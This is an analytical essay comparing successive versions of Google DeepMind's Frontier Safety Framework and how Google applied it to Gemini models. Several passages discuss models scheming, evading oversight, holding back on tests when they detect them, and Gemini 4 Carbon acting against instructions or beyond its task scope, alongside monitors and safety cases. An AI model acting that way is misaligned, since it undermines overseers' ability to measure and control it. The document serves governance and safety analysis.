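The other difficulty is that the remaining Principles are very general. They can still have some force inside Google, where expert reviewers use them to check products before launch and could block one on that basis. But Google weighs the benefits and risks itself, and outsiders usually cannot see how. It is hard to think of a change to the framework that the Principles would rule out. For example, they allowed Google to remove its safety cases for deceptive alignment in version 3.0, but would also have allowed it to keep them.

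Restoring the 2018 pledges would not commit Google to anything very specific about severe risks from frontier models. Those pledges covered products that Google might build for a harmful purpose, whereas the framework deals mostly with general models that turn out to be dangerous. The most relevant of the four pledges was the ban on technology likely to cause overall harm, but it let Google proceed where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. So if Google's commitments are only in the Principles, it has never promised anything very specific about these risks.

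The claim that the framework is only a means is also doubtful. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind writes that it will release a model at a threshold externally only after the governance function has found the remaining risk acceptable, and that it will review the framework at least once a year. Neither statement appears in the Principles, so anyone who relied on one would be relying on the framework, whatever Google says about where its commitments lie. The framework's place under the Principles is not enough to cancel such statements, though whether they amount to promises also depends on other factors. Google also invites this reliance when it cites outside testing as evidence that its models adhere to the framework.

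Replacing one means of keeping a commitment with another is harmless only if the new one works about as well. If Google drops a safeguard, it may have a better method, but people can reasonably ask what it is. That question is harder for Google to avoid because Dragan and colleagues said in the 2024 post that the framework would ensure that the company met its commitments. If so, weakening the framework puts those commitments in doubt, and its link to the AI Principles gives Google a reason to justify its revisions.

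Google DeepMind has a process that could produce this justification. Under version 3.1, its reviews must assess whether the framework is still appropriate for managing significant and severe risks, using evidence such as new research, evaluation results and Google's record of following its own rules. This is a better test than consistency with the Principles, because a revision could fail it. The assessment goes to Google's "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and Google DeepMind does not commit to publishing it.

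## Whether the revisions have followed the science

Google does not commit to publishing the assessments behind its revisions, but it has kept all four versions of the framework online. Google DeepMind lists them on its safety page, and version 3.1 links to the three it replaced. Anyone can therefore compare them and ask whether Google had learned something that called for each change.

### The argument from a young science

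Google has never set out its argument for revising the framework in one place, but it seems to go like this:

1. The science of severe AI risk is young.
2. The rules that Google writes now will therefore contain mistakes.
3. If Google could not change the rules, it would be stuck with the mistakes.
4. So Google should change the rules as evidence comes in.

Hardly anyone disputes that the science is young. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and contributed expertise to version 1.0, has written a template for company safety policies. The template calls the science of testing capabilities and assessing threats "emerging" and has companies plan to update their practices often. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind admitted that it was unclear how far its CCLs would translate into real-world harm.

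If a threshold is too high, Google releases a dangerous model without the right safeguards, and if it is too low, Google spends money and time protecting people from a model that could not have hurt them, and may keep a useful tool from them. Google wrote in version 2.0 that it had chosen its CCLs to be conservative, so it should expect to find more thresholds that are too low than too high. Some loosening over time would then be a normal result of learning and not a bad sign in itself.

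The third step is too strong, because a company can follow a rule and still replace it later. If it published its evidence along with the new rule, readers could see why the rule had changed.

Also, the conclusion supports only changes that come from evidence, not any that Google made because a rule had become awkward. Some rules hardly depend on the science. For example, Google can name the people who approve a release without knowing how well a model can design a pathogen.

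### The research behind the framework

Two months before version 1.0, a team at Google DeepMind published tests for dangerous capabilities and tried them on Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cyber security, self-proliferation (a model spreading and sustaining copies of itself) and a model's ability to reason about itself. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but saw early warning signs. It also asked professional forecasters when models were likely to pass such tests.

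The first set of CCLs only partly matched this research. Version 1.0 had thresholds for cyber attacks and for models that could run copies of themselves, and the team had tested for both. It also had thresholds for biological weapons and AI research, which the published tests did not cover. The 2024 tests covered persuasion, but the framework had no threshold for it until September 2025.

The stealth and situational awareness research of May 2025 relates more closely to a particular threshold. It consists of five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The researchers used the results to build a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model, was incapable of causing severe harm through scheming.

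Google cites this paper once in version 3.0 and once in version 3.1, both times in a footnote explaining what a safety case is, and not beside the misalignment thresholds, where it would be most relevant. Oddly, Google published a worked example of a misalignment safety case in May 2025, then removed such safety cases from the framework's misalignment section four months later. It weakened its rules on this point even as its research advanced. Version 3.1 then gave the first of the misalignment thresholds a proper process, about a year after the tests that would support it.

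Most of the other work that Google cites concerns methods. Google relies on RAND for its security scale. In version 2.0, it also cited research on control evaluations and a template from the UK's AI Safety Institute for arguing that a model is incapable of harm. It does not cite a study in any version to show why a CCL should be set at one level rather than another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) attributes the choice of risk domains to "early research", the same general phrase the framework uses.

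Google has published research on how to test models, but the thresholds are based mostly on internal threat models. Google has a good reason to keep some of that work private, since a detailed account of how a model could help with a biological attack might help an attacker. That reason applies to the CBRN and cyber thresholds, but not to the testing schedule or to who approves a release.

### What changed

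| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Google tests | Aim: every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | "Regularly", plus models that may show an exceptional jump | Before first external release, then after material capability gains | As in 3.0, but a gain must also threaten the case for accepting the risk |
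| Risk domains | Autonomy, biosecurity, cyber, ML R&D | CBRN, cyber, ML R&D, deceptive alignment | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, ML R&D, misalignment | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, and ML R&D merged with misalignment |
| Lower thresholds (TCLs) | None | None | None | CBRN; stealth and situational awareness |
| Speed-up of AI research | Could reach e.g. 3x in algorithmic progress | Can or has reached "e.g. 2x" in AI progress | Has "substantially" accelerated progress, no number | As in 3.0 |
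| Security | Google's own scale, with no level assigned to any CCL | RAND level 2 for CBRN and cyber, 3 and 4 for ML R&D | As in 2.0, with level 2 for manipulation | 2+ for misuse, 3 and 4 for ML R&D |
| If safeguards are not ready | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols | The response "may involve" a hold | No hold clause | No hold clause |
| Who decides | Not stated | Names three councils as examples | An unnamed "governance function" | As in 3.0 |
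| Review | Periodic | Periodic | "Updated" at least once a year | "Reviewed" at least once a year |
| List of future work | Five items | Five items | None | None |

### From a testing schedule to testing at release

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single measure of a model's performance that combines its size, data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. Google roughly estimates that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

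To match this schedule, Google planned to design the tests so that it was confident any model would pass them before coming within one testing interval of a CCL. A model that did not pass was probably more than one interval away, so Google could wait for the next round.

Version 2.0 replaced the intervals with the word "regularly". From version 3.0, Google would assess a new frontier model before its first external release, and again if the model gained meaningful new capabilities or improved materially. Version 3.1 requires a repeat of the full assessment only if Google DeepMind also believes the gain could materially undermine its case for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind may also skip the assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk.

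This change has a decent scientific argument behind it, though Google did not make it. Developers can get large gains from post-training and from giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem, and a schedule based on training compute could miss those gains. In version 3.1 Google checks for new capabilities after post-training runs and says it will seek to give models suitable extra computing power in its tests. Some of these checks may well happen more often than they did under the old schedule.

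However, the old schedule applied while Google was developing a model, whereas the required full assessment now comes before release. Suppose that Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, spends four months writing research code inside Google before anyone outside uses it. Under version 1.0, Google aimed to test it within that time. Under version 3.1, Google needs approval for high-risk internal uses if Larch has reached a threshold for ML R&D or misalignment, but it can only know this if it has already tested the model. Google says that it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so it may test early, but it no longer says how early.

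### The missing number for AI research

The AI research thresholds in versions 1.0 and 2.0 measure different things. The 3x in version 1.0 referred to algorithmic progress, while the 2x in version 2.0 referred to AI progress as a whole, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The change from 3x to 2x therefore doesn't show that Google lowered the threshold, which it later appears to have abandoned.

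If half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, a model that tripled the pace of algorithmic progress alone would double the pace of AI progress overall. On that assumption, the two versions set the same threshold. Google did not say whether it had this calculation in mind.

Google also loosened the wording of the threshold in version 3.0. In version 1.0 a model qualified if it *could* speed up research when widely deployed, and in version 2.0 if it *can or has* done so. Since version 3.0 a model has qualified only if Google has used it to speed up AI progress, so a model with the ability can stay below the threshold until Google uses it that way.

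Google's general reason for rewriting its thresholds, given by Flynn and colleagues, was that version 3.0 "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. This fits Google's decision to drop the version 2.0 threshold for cheap, automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, leaving only the cyber threshold for high-impact attacks. But it also removed the figure from that remaining threshold, which had required a cost reduction of at least ten times, and it is hard to see how that sharpens the definition.

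The best defence of dropping the numbers is that nobody can yet measure these things well, so a figure would suggest a precision that Google does not have. Google could be right about that, but without a figure its results are harder to interpret when it applies the threshold. One of the main findings on AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that there is no "significant" end-to-end acceleration. If the threshold were 2x, readers would know roughly what Google was ruling out, but they cannot tell whether it would call a 50 per cent speed-up significant.

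Google reached this finding through what it calls a holistic assessment, in which staff weigh many kinds of evidence together. Mowshowitz sees a trend toward such assessments at all the major laboratories. He thinks they work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look safe, though the practical decisions so far have seemed reasonable to him.

### Domains that came and went

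Google DeepMind explained the removal of the autonomy domain better than almost any other change. The domain's threshold had covered a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. In a footnote to version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse of such a model by people, its threat models suggested that no extra deployment safeguards would be needed and that RAND's second security level would be enough. The threat models are not public.

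The explanation soon stopped being true. The misalignment section had taken over most of the autonomy risk, but in version 3.0 Google made that section illustrative, which left it without any rules of its own. Version 3.1 restored a process there, but only for models that can evade oversight. A model that is good at renting servers and copying itself does not reach that threshold unless it is also stealthy and aware of its situation. Google did not revisit the footnote's reasoning in either version.

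In version 2.0 Google also dropped a threshold for models that could help someone with a PhD develop new biological threats, without explaining why in the framework. In version 1.0 it had argued that a very small number of biological agents could do exceptional harm and that discovering more of them could make a severe attack or accident more likely. The remaining CBRN threshold covered only people with few resources. Version 3.0 extended it to people with medium resources, which could cover some experts again, depending on the scenarios Google uses.

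The additions are easier to follow. Google named chemical, radiological and nuclear threats as candidates in version 1.0 because it was already testing for them, and added them in the next version. For manipulation, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new threshold "builds on and operationalizes" Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google credited few other changes to a line of research, and the framework itself cites none of the manipulation research.

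### What happened to the hold clause

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". More precise tests would have counted as such a protocol, so Google never flatly promised to stop. Either course had to ensure that no model reached a critical capability level (CCL) without appropriate security, and that Google did not deploy a model at a CCL without appropriate safeguards.

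Version 2.0 weakened this. A hold became something that the response plan "may involve", and Google no longer stated the result that it had to achieve. Version 1.0's trigger required only that the safeguards were not ready, whereas under version 2.0 Google first had to judge that the readily available safeguards might not be sufficient.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no hold clause, but other rules have some of the same effect. Google may release a model at a CCL externally only after the governance function has accepted the risk. This rule is firmer on release than the phrase "may involve", and broader than the equivalent rule in version 2.0, which applied only to general release. A model that fails the review stays inside the company, which amounts to a hold on deployment.

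Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind accepts further development of a model at a CCL if the security around its weights meets the recommended level, or if Google otherwise judges that security adequate. Suppose that Larch reaches the CBRN CCL while its weights have only level 2 protection, and Google judges this inadequate. Larch then fails the test for further development, which implies that training should stop. But Google does not say that it would stop, and its engineers might continue training while they fixed the security. The condition also applies only once Larch has reached the CCL, whereas in version 1.0 Google intended to have the security ready before then.

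Google might reply that a list of conditions for acceptable risk is better than a vague promise to pause, because staff then know what they have to achieve. This argument has some merit, and version 3.1 made it stronger. Under version 3.0, Google would accept a model at a CCL "if, for example," certain conditions held, so it could have accepted one on other grounds. Version 3.1 tightened the rule by deleting "for example", which Google did not mention in its record of changes.

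Google did not explain why it removed the hold clause, either in version 3.0 or in the announcement by Flynn and colleagues. The science being new does not explain the removal either, because a company has more use for a rule about stopping when it is unsure whether its safeguards work. Better evidence might have justified changing *when* the rule applied, for instance if Google had found that its warning thresholds were reached far too early, but Google has not reported such a finding.

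Competition would be a more natural explanation. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, society may gain little, and in version 2.0 Google made its adoption of the protocols depend partly on what other developers did. That is a claim about how companies behave, so Google could have made it in 2024 without any new research on what models can do.

Keeping the clause might not have made a difference so far. When Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the cyber and CBRN CCLs, it put safeguards in place before release, and version 1.0 would have required a hold only if those safeguards had been missing. But Google wrote the clause with models like Argon in mind, and had removed it a year before Argon arrived.

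### Who decides, and how often Google looks again

Google named decision-makers only in version 2.0. It gave the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve the response plan when a model passed an alert threshold. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was carrying out the framework.

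Version 3.0 dropped all three names, along with the step in which a governance body approves the response plan. Governance now comes in later, when someone has to accept the risk before deployment. Google may have reorganised, since its latest progress report (Google, 2026) names other bodies. A company also has some reason to leave out names that will soon be out of date, but Google has revised the framework every seven to nine months and could have updated them.

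The yearly clause changed less. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", and sooner if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, had been materially undermined. In version 3.1, it changed "updated" to "reviewed" and kept the rest almost as it was.

"Reviewed" is arguably the more sensible word, because a company that must update a document every year has to find something to change even when the evidence supports the existing rules. But outsiders cannot see a review that ends with no change, so if Google publishes nothing by April 2027, they will not know from the framework whether it carried out the review.

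### The promised future work

Version 1.0 ends with a list of five things Google DeepMind meant to address in future versions. The list is the best available record of what the company thought it still had to learn.

Google DeepMind wanted more precise risk models and intended to take steps to forecast when AI models would reach each Critical Capability Level (CCL). It has since written scenarios for every domain, and version 3.1 has a glossary defining terms that earlier versions left vague. The thresholds contain fewer numbers than they did in 2024 and 2025. None of the later versions contains a forecast, even though Google's researchers had collected some before version 1.0 came out.

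Google has made more visible progress on drawing out the most a model can do. The Argon report has separate sections on this for the overall assessment, cyber attacks and manipulation. In the framework, the commitment began in version 1.0 as a footnote about foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding. Version 3.1 also requires Google to seek to use suitable computing power.

The third item was a plan to match each CCL to a level of security and a level of deployment safeguards. Google did this for security in version 2.0 but decided against it for deployment. Version 1.0 had several levels of deployment safeguards, and only one of them required a safety case. In version 2.0 Google turned that level into a standard process for every CCL, explaining in another footnote that it thought the process was worth applying to all of them. This extended safety cases to more models, but it dropped the old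 level's requirement that safeguards keep incidents below a number fixed in advance.

Security is harder to compare. In version 1.0, the lowest security level above ordinary industry practice was roughly equal to RAND's level 3, yet in version 2.0 Google recommended only level 2 for CBRN and cyber. This may not have been a reduction, because in version 1.0 Google had not assigned security levels to any CCL and was citing an earlier RAND paper.

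Google also planned to add risks, and it has since added misalignment, with the reversals already described, and the rest of CBRN. It said that it might also need higher CCLs in existing domains, especially when models came close to those already set. The only higher level it has added, the second instrumental-reasoning threshold, lasted from version 2.0 until version 3.1. The TCLs extend the framework downwards, to less serious harm. Google now cannot rule out that a model is approaching two of its CCLs, so its own reasoning from 2024 suggests that the next version should have higher ones.

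The last item was to involve outside authorities and experts. Google had been considering whether to alert them when a model reached an evaluation threshold. In version 2.0 it adopted a narrower rule, under which it aims to inform governments only when a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk. Google has done more with outside testers than it promised in the framework, which commits it only to considering external evaluations "as appropriate". The Argon report has sections on independent testing for all three misuse domains.

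Version 2.0 listed five items, three of them carried over from the first list. The two new ones were a way to handle models that reason in ways monitors could no longer catch, and a broader response to AI that speeds up AI research, so that social institutions could keep up. Google has since removed the threshold that the first new item addressed. For the second, version 3.0 added safety cases for internal use, which help but still concern Google's own deployments, and Google had been looking for measures that went beyond those.

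Neither version 3.0 nor 3.1 has a list of future work. Google still says it expects the framework to evolve substantially, but no longer says which parts it thinks are unfinished.

### Four tests for each change

If Google is following the science in its revisions, it should usually be able to give a reason for a change and point to some evidence. The changes should not all loosen the rules, unless the original thresholds were clearly too cautious. An outsider who follows the research should also be able to predict some of the changes, although this is the weakest test because good evidence can surprise everybody.

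| Change | Reason given? | Evidence cited? | Direction | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing schedule replaced (2.0, 3.0) | No | No | Mixed | No |
| Autonomy domain removed (2.0) | Yes | Unpublished threat models | Looser | No |
| Threshold for expert biological threats removed (2.0) | No | No | Looser | No |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats added (2.0) | Partly, in 1.0 | No | Tighter | Yes |
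| Hold clause weakened (2.0), then removed (3.0) | No | No | Looser on development | No |
| Figure for AI research dropped (3.0) | In general terms | No | Looser | No |
| Manipulation added (3.0) | Yes | Google's research, in general terms | Tighter | Partly |
| Safety cases extended to internal use (3.0) | Yes | No | Tighter | Partly |
| Councils no longer named (3.0) | No | No | Looser | No |
| Security raised to level 2+ (3.1) | Yes | No | Tighter | No |
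| TCLs added (3.1) | Yes | No | Tighter | No |
| Yearly "updated" became "reviewed" (3.1) | No | No | Looser | No |

Google's revisions have both tightened and relaxed its rules, which is evidence that it doesn't use revision only to relax them. In version 3.0, Google said that its recommended security levels might change as its understanding improved, and both of its examples were reasons to lower them. It then raised the level to 2+ for all three misuse domains. frontierrisk judges that version 3.1 improved the framework overall, but notes that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

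Google gave at least a partial reason for every change in the table that tightened the framework. Among the listed changes that loosened it, Google gave a specific explanation only for removing the autonomy domain. This could be ordinary corporate publicity, in which a company announces its improvements and leaves people to find the rest. Google may have had reasons for the other changes, but apart from whatever the law now obliges it to explain, readers have to trust that those changes followed the evidence, and they are the ones readers would most want to check.

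Even the tighter rules often lack a matching explanation. According to its change list, Google raised its recommended security to level 2+ to protect against insiders and non-state groups. But the rationale beside each of the three thresholds is almost word for word the one given for level 2 seven months earlier. For CBRN, the rationale is still that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft. Google may have learned of a new threat in those seven months or reconsidered an old one.

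Google has added kinds of harm, lower thresholds and stronger protection for model weights. It has mostly removed information that outsiders could have used to check on the company, such as the testing intervals, the numerical thresholds, the names of the councils and the list of unfinished work. New evidence about AI risk could well justify the additions, but it is less likely to explain the removals, because a better understanding of the risks would normally make it easier to state a threshold precisely or to say what remains unknown.

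Google explained its removal of the autonomy domain in a three-sentence footnote, with enough detail for readers to notice when the reasoning stopped holding. A note of the same length on the hold clause would let them judge whether Google had learned something about pausing or no longer wanted to promise to pause.

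## How much judgement the framework leaves to Google

Version 3.1 of the framework leaves many decisions to Google's own staff, so Google can get different results without rewriting it. Staff judge whether a model has reached a threshold and choose the safeguards if it has. In some cases they can also decide that a particular model does not need a step the framework sets out.

Google DeepMind acknowledges some of this judgement in a note beneath the rules on accepting risk. It writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It adds that staff should judge a safeguard's effects as a whole and in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Staff deciding whether a safeguard is sufficient can therefore consider how much a stronger one would hinder innovation.

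### Judging thresholds

Google defines every CCL in words rather than as a test score. The alert thresholds that come before the CCLs may draw on expert opinion and other information as well as test results. Someone therefore has to interpret the evidence each time.

When a model passes an alert threshold, staff may move the threshold if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL. This may be right if, for example, a biology test turns out to be easier than its designers thought, because harmless models would keep passing it and staff would learn to ignore the alerts. The danger is that staff reconsider the threshold just after a model has crossed it, when the company has the most to gain from deciding it was too low. Google has to analyse the model first, but it consults outside experts only "as needed", and version 3.1 does not require it to announce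 the new threshold.

Staff also decide whether an updated model has improved enough to need a new full assessment. Google's example is an update that reaches a CCL the previous version had not. This is slightly circular, since staff would normally run the full assessment to find out whether a model has reached a CCL. Google addresses this with a simpler check after each round of post-training, based on factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. Staff "may also" run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests, but they do not have to.

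### Choosing safeguards and waiving them

Google lists examples of safeguards and lets staff choose the specific ones when a model reaches a threshold. Google says this is because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. That is reasonable, because people keep finding new ways around models' refusals, and a list fixed in April 2026 would soon be out of date.

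Google sets out a procedure for assessing safeguards, under which they are adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". Google does not define that level.

Google's waiver for low-risk external releases is fairly narrow. Google may skip the full assessment only if the governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. If that threshold is a CCL, the finding must include a safety case.

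The waiver for security is much looser. Google recommends a security level for each CCL, but it may also accept weaker protection if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". It gives two examples of when weaker protection might be adequate.

One exception applies when the protection already in place matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. Google does not say whether it means its own models or other companies'. If it means other companies', the exception makes some sense, because guarding one model closely achieves little if thieves can take an equally capable one from somewhere else. But if every developer reasoned this way, they would all end up with the security of the most careless one. Google partly acknowledges this problem when it writes that its recommended levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them.

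In the other example, Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The clause applies at every CCL, including the one for models that can fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers. Google recommends security level 4 for such a model and warns that unrestricted access to it "could be catastrophic" if society had no effective defence. Yet it could accept the model's security by judging that open release would do more good than harm. Before publishing the weights, Google would still have to judge the remaining risk of severe harm acceptable, which seems very unlikely. But it could have limited the exception to the lower thresholds, where open release is realistic.

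### One model, released or refused

Larch, the imaginary model strong in biology, can show how much depends on these judgements. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that Google's experts put the chance of a certain kind of biological attack, by people with modest resources and no help from generative AI, at 1 in 100,000 each year. They think the attack would kill 200,000 people. They estimate that if those people had Larch without safeguards, the chance would double to 2 in 100,000. The additional expected harm is the increase in probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

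1/100,000 × 200,000 = 2 deaths a year

A model reaches the CBRN CCL if the help it gives in Google's scenarios results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google does not say whether "severe scale" describes the attack or the added expected harm. If it describes the attack, Larch has reached the CCL, because the attack would be severe and Larch makes it more likely. If it describes the added expected harm, two deaths a year probably falls short.

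On the second reading, Larch's effect on the likelihood of the attack is too small to reach the CCL. Larch might not reach the lower threshold, the CBRN TCL, either, at least in this scenario. Google defines the TCL by attacks that do significant but not severe harm, and an attack that kills 200,000 people is too severe to fit that definition.

The estimates are also sensitive to error. If the experts had underestimated Larch's effect on the chance of an attack by a factor of 100, the added harm would be 200 deaths a year. An error of that size is plausible, since Google called its own estimates for Gemini 3 Pro highly uncertain.

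If Google takes the stricter reading and accepts that Larch has reached the CCL, it has several decisions left to make. At each one, it could go ahead or hold back and still comply with version 3.1.

| Decision | A reason to go ahead | A reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Letting 30 outside biologists try Larch | The release is small and private, and the governance function accepts the safety case | The safeguards in the safety case are new and nobody has attacked them yet |
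| Judging the safeguards for general release | Hired testers needed 200 hours to find one jailbreak, which Google has patched | Attackers can spend longer, and if one of them posts a new jailbreak online it helps them all |
| Weighing past misuse | Google knows of few attempts to misuse comparable models | Companies may have missed attempts |
| Comparing Larch with rivals | A rival's public model gives similar help and has weaker protection | Google is unsure how capable the rival's model is |
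| Accepting the security of the weights | Larch has level 2 protection, as do comparable models | Google recommends level 2+ for this CCL |

Google says its risk assessment "could" take these factors into account but doesn't give any of them a weight. Two teams could therefore follow the procedure carefully with the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

The comparison with rivals only requires Larch to be better protected than the worst-protected comparable model that people can already use. If that rival later fixes its safeguards, Larch may become the easiest source of help for an attacker. Google says it may update its assessments after release, but its own incident monitoring would not necessarily detect a rival's improvement.

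If Google decides not to release Larch, it can still use the model internally. Google judges that ordinary controls, such as background checks and access limits, deal with the risk of its own staff misusing it.

Google aims to tell a government about a risk only if the risk is unmitigated and material, and only where sharing the information will help to make frontier AI safer. If Google released Larch, it would have judged the risk acceptable, so it would be unlikely to call it unmitigated. If it kept Larch inside the company, it could argue that the public faced no material risk. Either way, Google might tell governments nothing under this clause about a model that could help people carry out a biological attack. The clause fits best when something has gone wrong, for example if thieves have copied the weights.

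Google can of course tell a government anyway, and elsewhere in the framework it says that it may engage governments "where appropriate".

### What Google has done with this room

Google's most revealing recent decision was to do more than its framework called for with Gemini 4 Argon, which might have been approaching the cyber and CBRN CCLs. "Approaching" is closer to the definition of an alert threshold than of a CCL, and after an alert, version 3.1 calls only for a closer look and a response plan. As Mowshowitz summarises them, Google's safeguards include classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, probes that read its internal state, monitors on its written reasoning, and action against users' accounts. He wanted more detail, which Google withheld to protect trade secrets.

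Google also released Argon in stages. When it introduced the model on 30 September 2026, it gave access only to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Programme, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model to hunt security* reported. The company said it would collect feedback and improve the safeguards before a wider release, and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for pre-release access to models. About two weeks later it opened Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers worldwide, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*.

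However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon "without cyber guardrails", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. So Google removed these guardrails for some outsiders even though the model might have been close to its cyber threshold.

Google could justify this under Version 3.1 in several ways. Because it had found only that Argon might be approaching the CCL, it could say that the safeguards for models at the CCL did not yet apply. Even if they did, staff could count a small release to vetted defenders as lower risk, and the rules on misuse safeguards would not cover Google's own teams. The decision may also have been a good one. Argon can find, confirm and patch software flaws by itself, and Google says the model found one that other frontier models had missed,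 in a healthcare package used by hospitals worldwide. A version that refused to discuss how attacks work would be much less useful to defenders. But a vetted user can still leak what they learn or lose control of an account, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight Google gave these risks.

Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model for software engineering and security, first to a subset of cyber defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that, in outside evaluations without guardrails, the model scored 88.2 per cent on a benchmark for finding flaws in real software and 54.8 per cent on one for working out whether a flaw can be exploited. These scores are hard to relate to the cyber CCL, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm, so deciding whether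 a model has reached it still takes judgement.

Google also reported improvements in Carbon's behaviour. In coding work with Google's own teams, alerts about serious conduct that went against instructions fell by almost 80 per cent, and Carbon took 26 per cent fewer actions beyond the scope of its task. Under version 3.1, such evidence can count towards accepting a model at an ML R&D or misalignment threshold, because Google weighs how likely a model is to misbehave as well as its capabilities. The framework does not specify how large an improvement would be enough.

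Whether Carbon needed a full assessment depends on how Google classifies it. Google generally treats two systems as versions of one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. If Carbon shares Argon's training run, staff had to repeat the assessment only if they believed Carbon's gains could undermine the case for accepting the risk. If Carbon is a new model, it needed an assessment before anyone outside Google used it, unless the first release to defenders counted as low-risk.

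Google has also used its own judgement about how much of this evidence to publish, and when. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that summarises a model's tests and limits, as Fortune (2025) reported. It had one by May. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company will publish a detailed technical report once per family of models, and the next only after the 2.5 series is generally available, so people could use the preview before they could read that report. The later *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that Google may update model cards, for instance with new evaluations.

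Google's researchers built a safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is similarly unclear from what Google has published whether anyone used it in deciding to release the model or whether it was only research.

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate report on how it had applied the framework. Mowshowitz was still disappointed by how little Google disclosed about the external testing, because it did not name the testers. He argued that testers whose names were public could confirm the basic facts at release, even if their careful reports took longer.

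Google said in the 217-page Argon report that it had expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and the risks called for "greater transparency and accountability to the public". It added assessments, including one of the overall risk of losing control of its models. Mowshowitz welcomed the length but often could not tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead.

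### Whether Google needs this much room

Tests of dangerous abilities are too unreliable for a company to base release decisions on scores alone. Argon was much more aware of being tested than earlier models were, and a model that detects a test can score below its actual ability. Staff who read the model's answers may notice something the scores don't show, and a rigid rule would stop them from acting on it.

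However, much of this unreliability makes a dangerous model look safe. A model may hold back on purpose, or a tester may try less hard than an attacker would, which Google itself treats as a reason for caution. These are good reasons to let staff add safeguards to a model that did well in its tests, and Google was similarly cautious with Argon. They don't support letting staff excuse a model that did badly.

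Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. A model may answer exam questions about a pathogen and still be little help to someone in a laboratory. Staff who see this need some way to account for it, and raising an alert threshold is a reasonable one. The security waiver is different because Google can use it after accepting that a model is at a CCL, when unreliable tests no longer do much to justify it.

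Fixed rules can also cause problems when the tests are accurate. If Google had required any model near the cyber CCL to refuse to help anyone exploit a software flaw, the rule would have kept Argon's full abilities from the defenders best placed to use them. A more detailed rule could have avoided this, for example by giving vetted defenders the unguarded model on stated conditions, such as identity checks and a record of how they use it. Google may well impose such conditions on its partners, but the framework does not list them.

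Google's other reason for not recommending more security at the cyber and manipulation thresholds is that it would hold back innovation. Safeguards also affect users, since a cautious model refuses some legitimate questions. A company cannot sensibly ignore these drawbacks. But Google gains from releasing a model, while most of the people a biological attack would harm have no say in the decision. Even an honest reviewer at Google might lean towards release without noticing, especially when a rival has just launched something better.

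So far there is little sign that Google has abused its discretion. Even Mowshowitz, who complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything", has found the major laboratories' decisions reasonable. This record is some evidence that the people involved have used their judgement well, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do with a commercially important model that was clearly past a CCL, because Google has not reported one.

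Outside reviewers have mostly criticised Google for saying little about how it reaches its judgements. The review by frontierrisk, whose author works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares version 3.1 with earlier versions and lists strengths and weaknesses. The reviewer criticises Google for not saying who is responsible for which decisions, how staff escalate a concern, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also wants Google to say when it will involve outside experts, what they will do and what information they will receive. Anthropic, by comparison, has said that it will seek outside review of its published risk reports under certain conditions.

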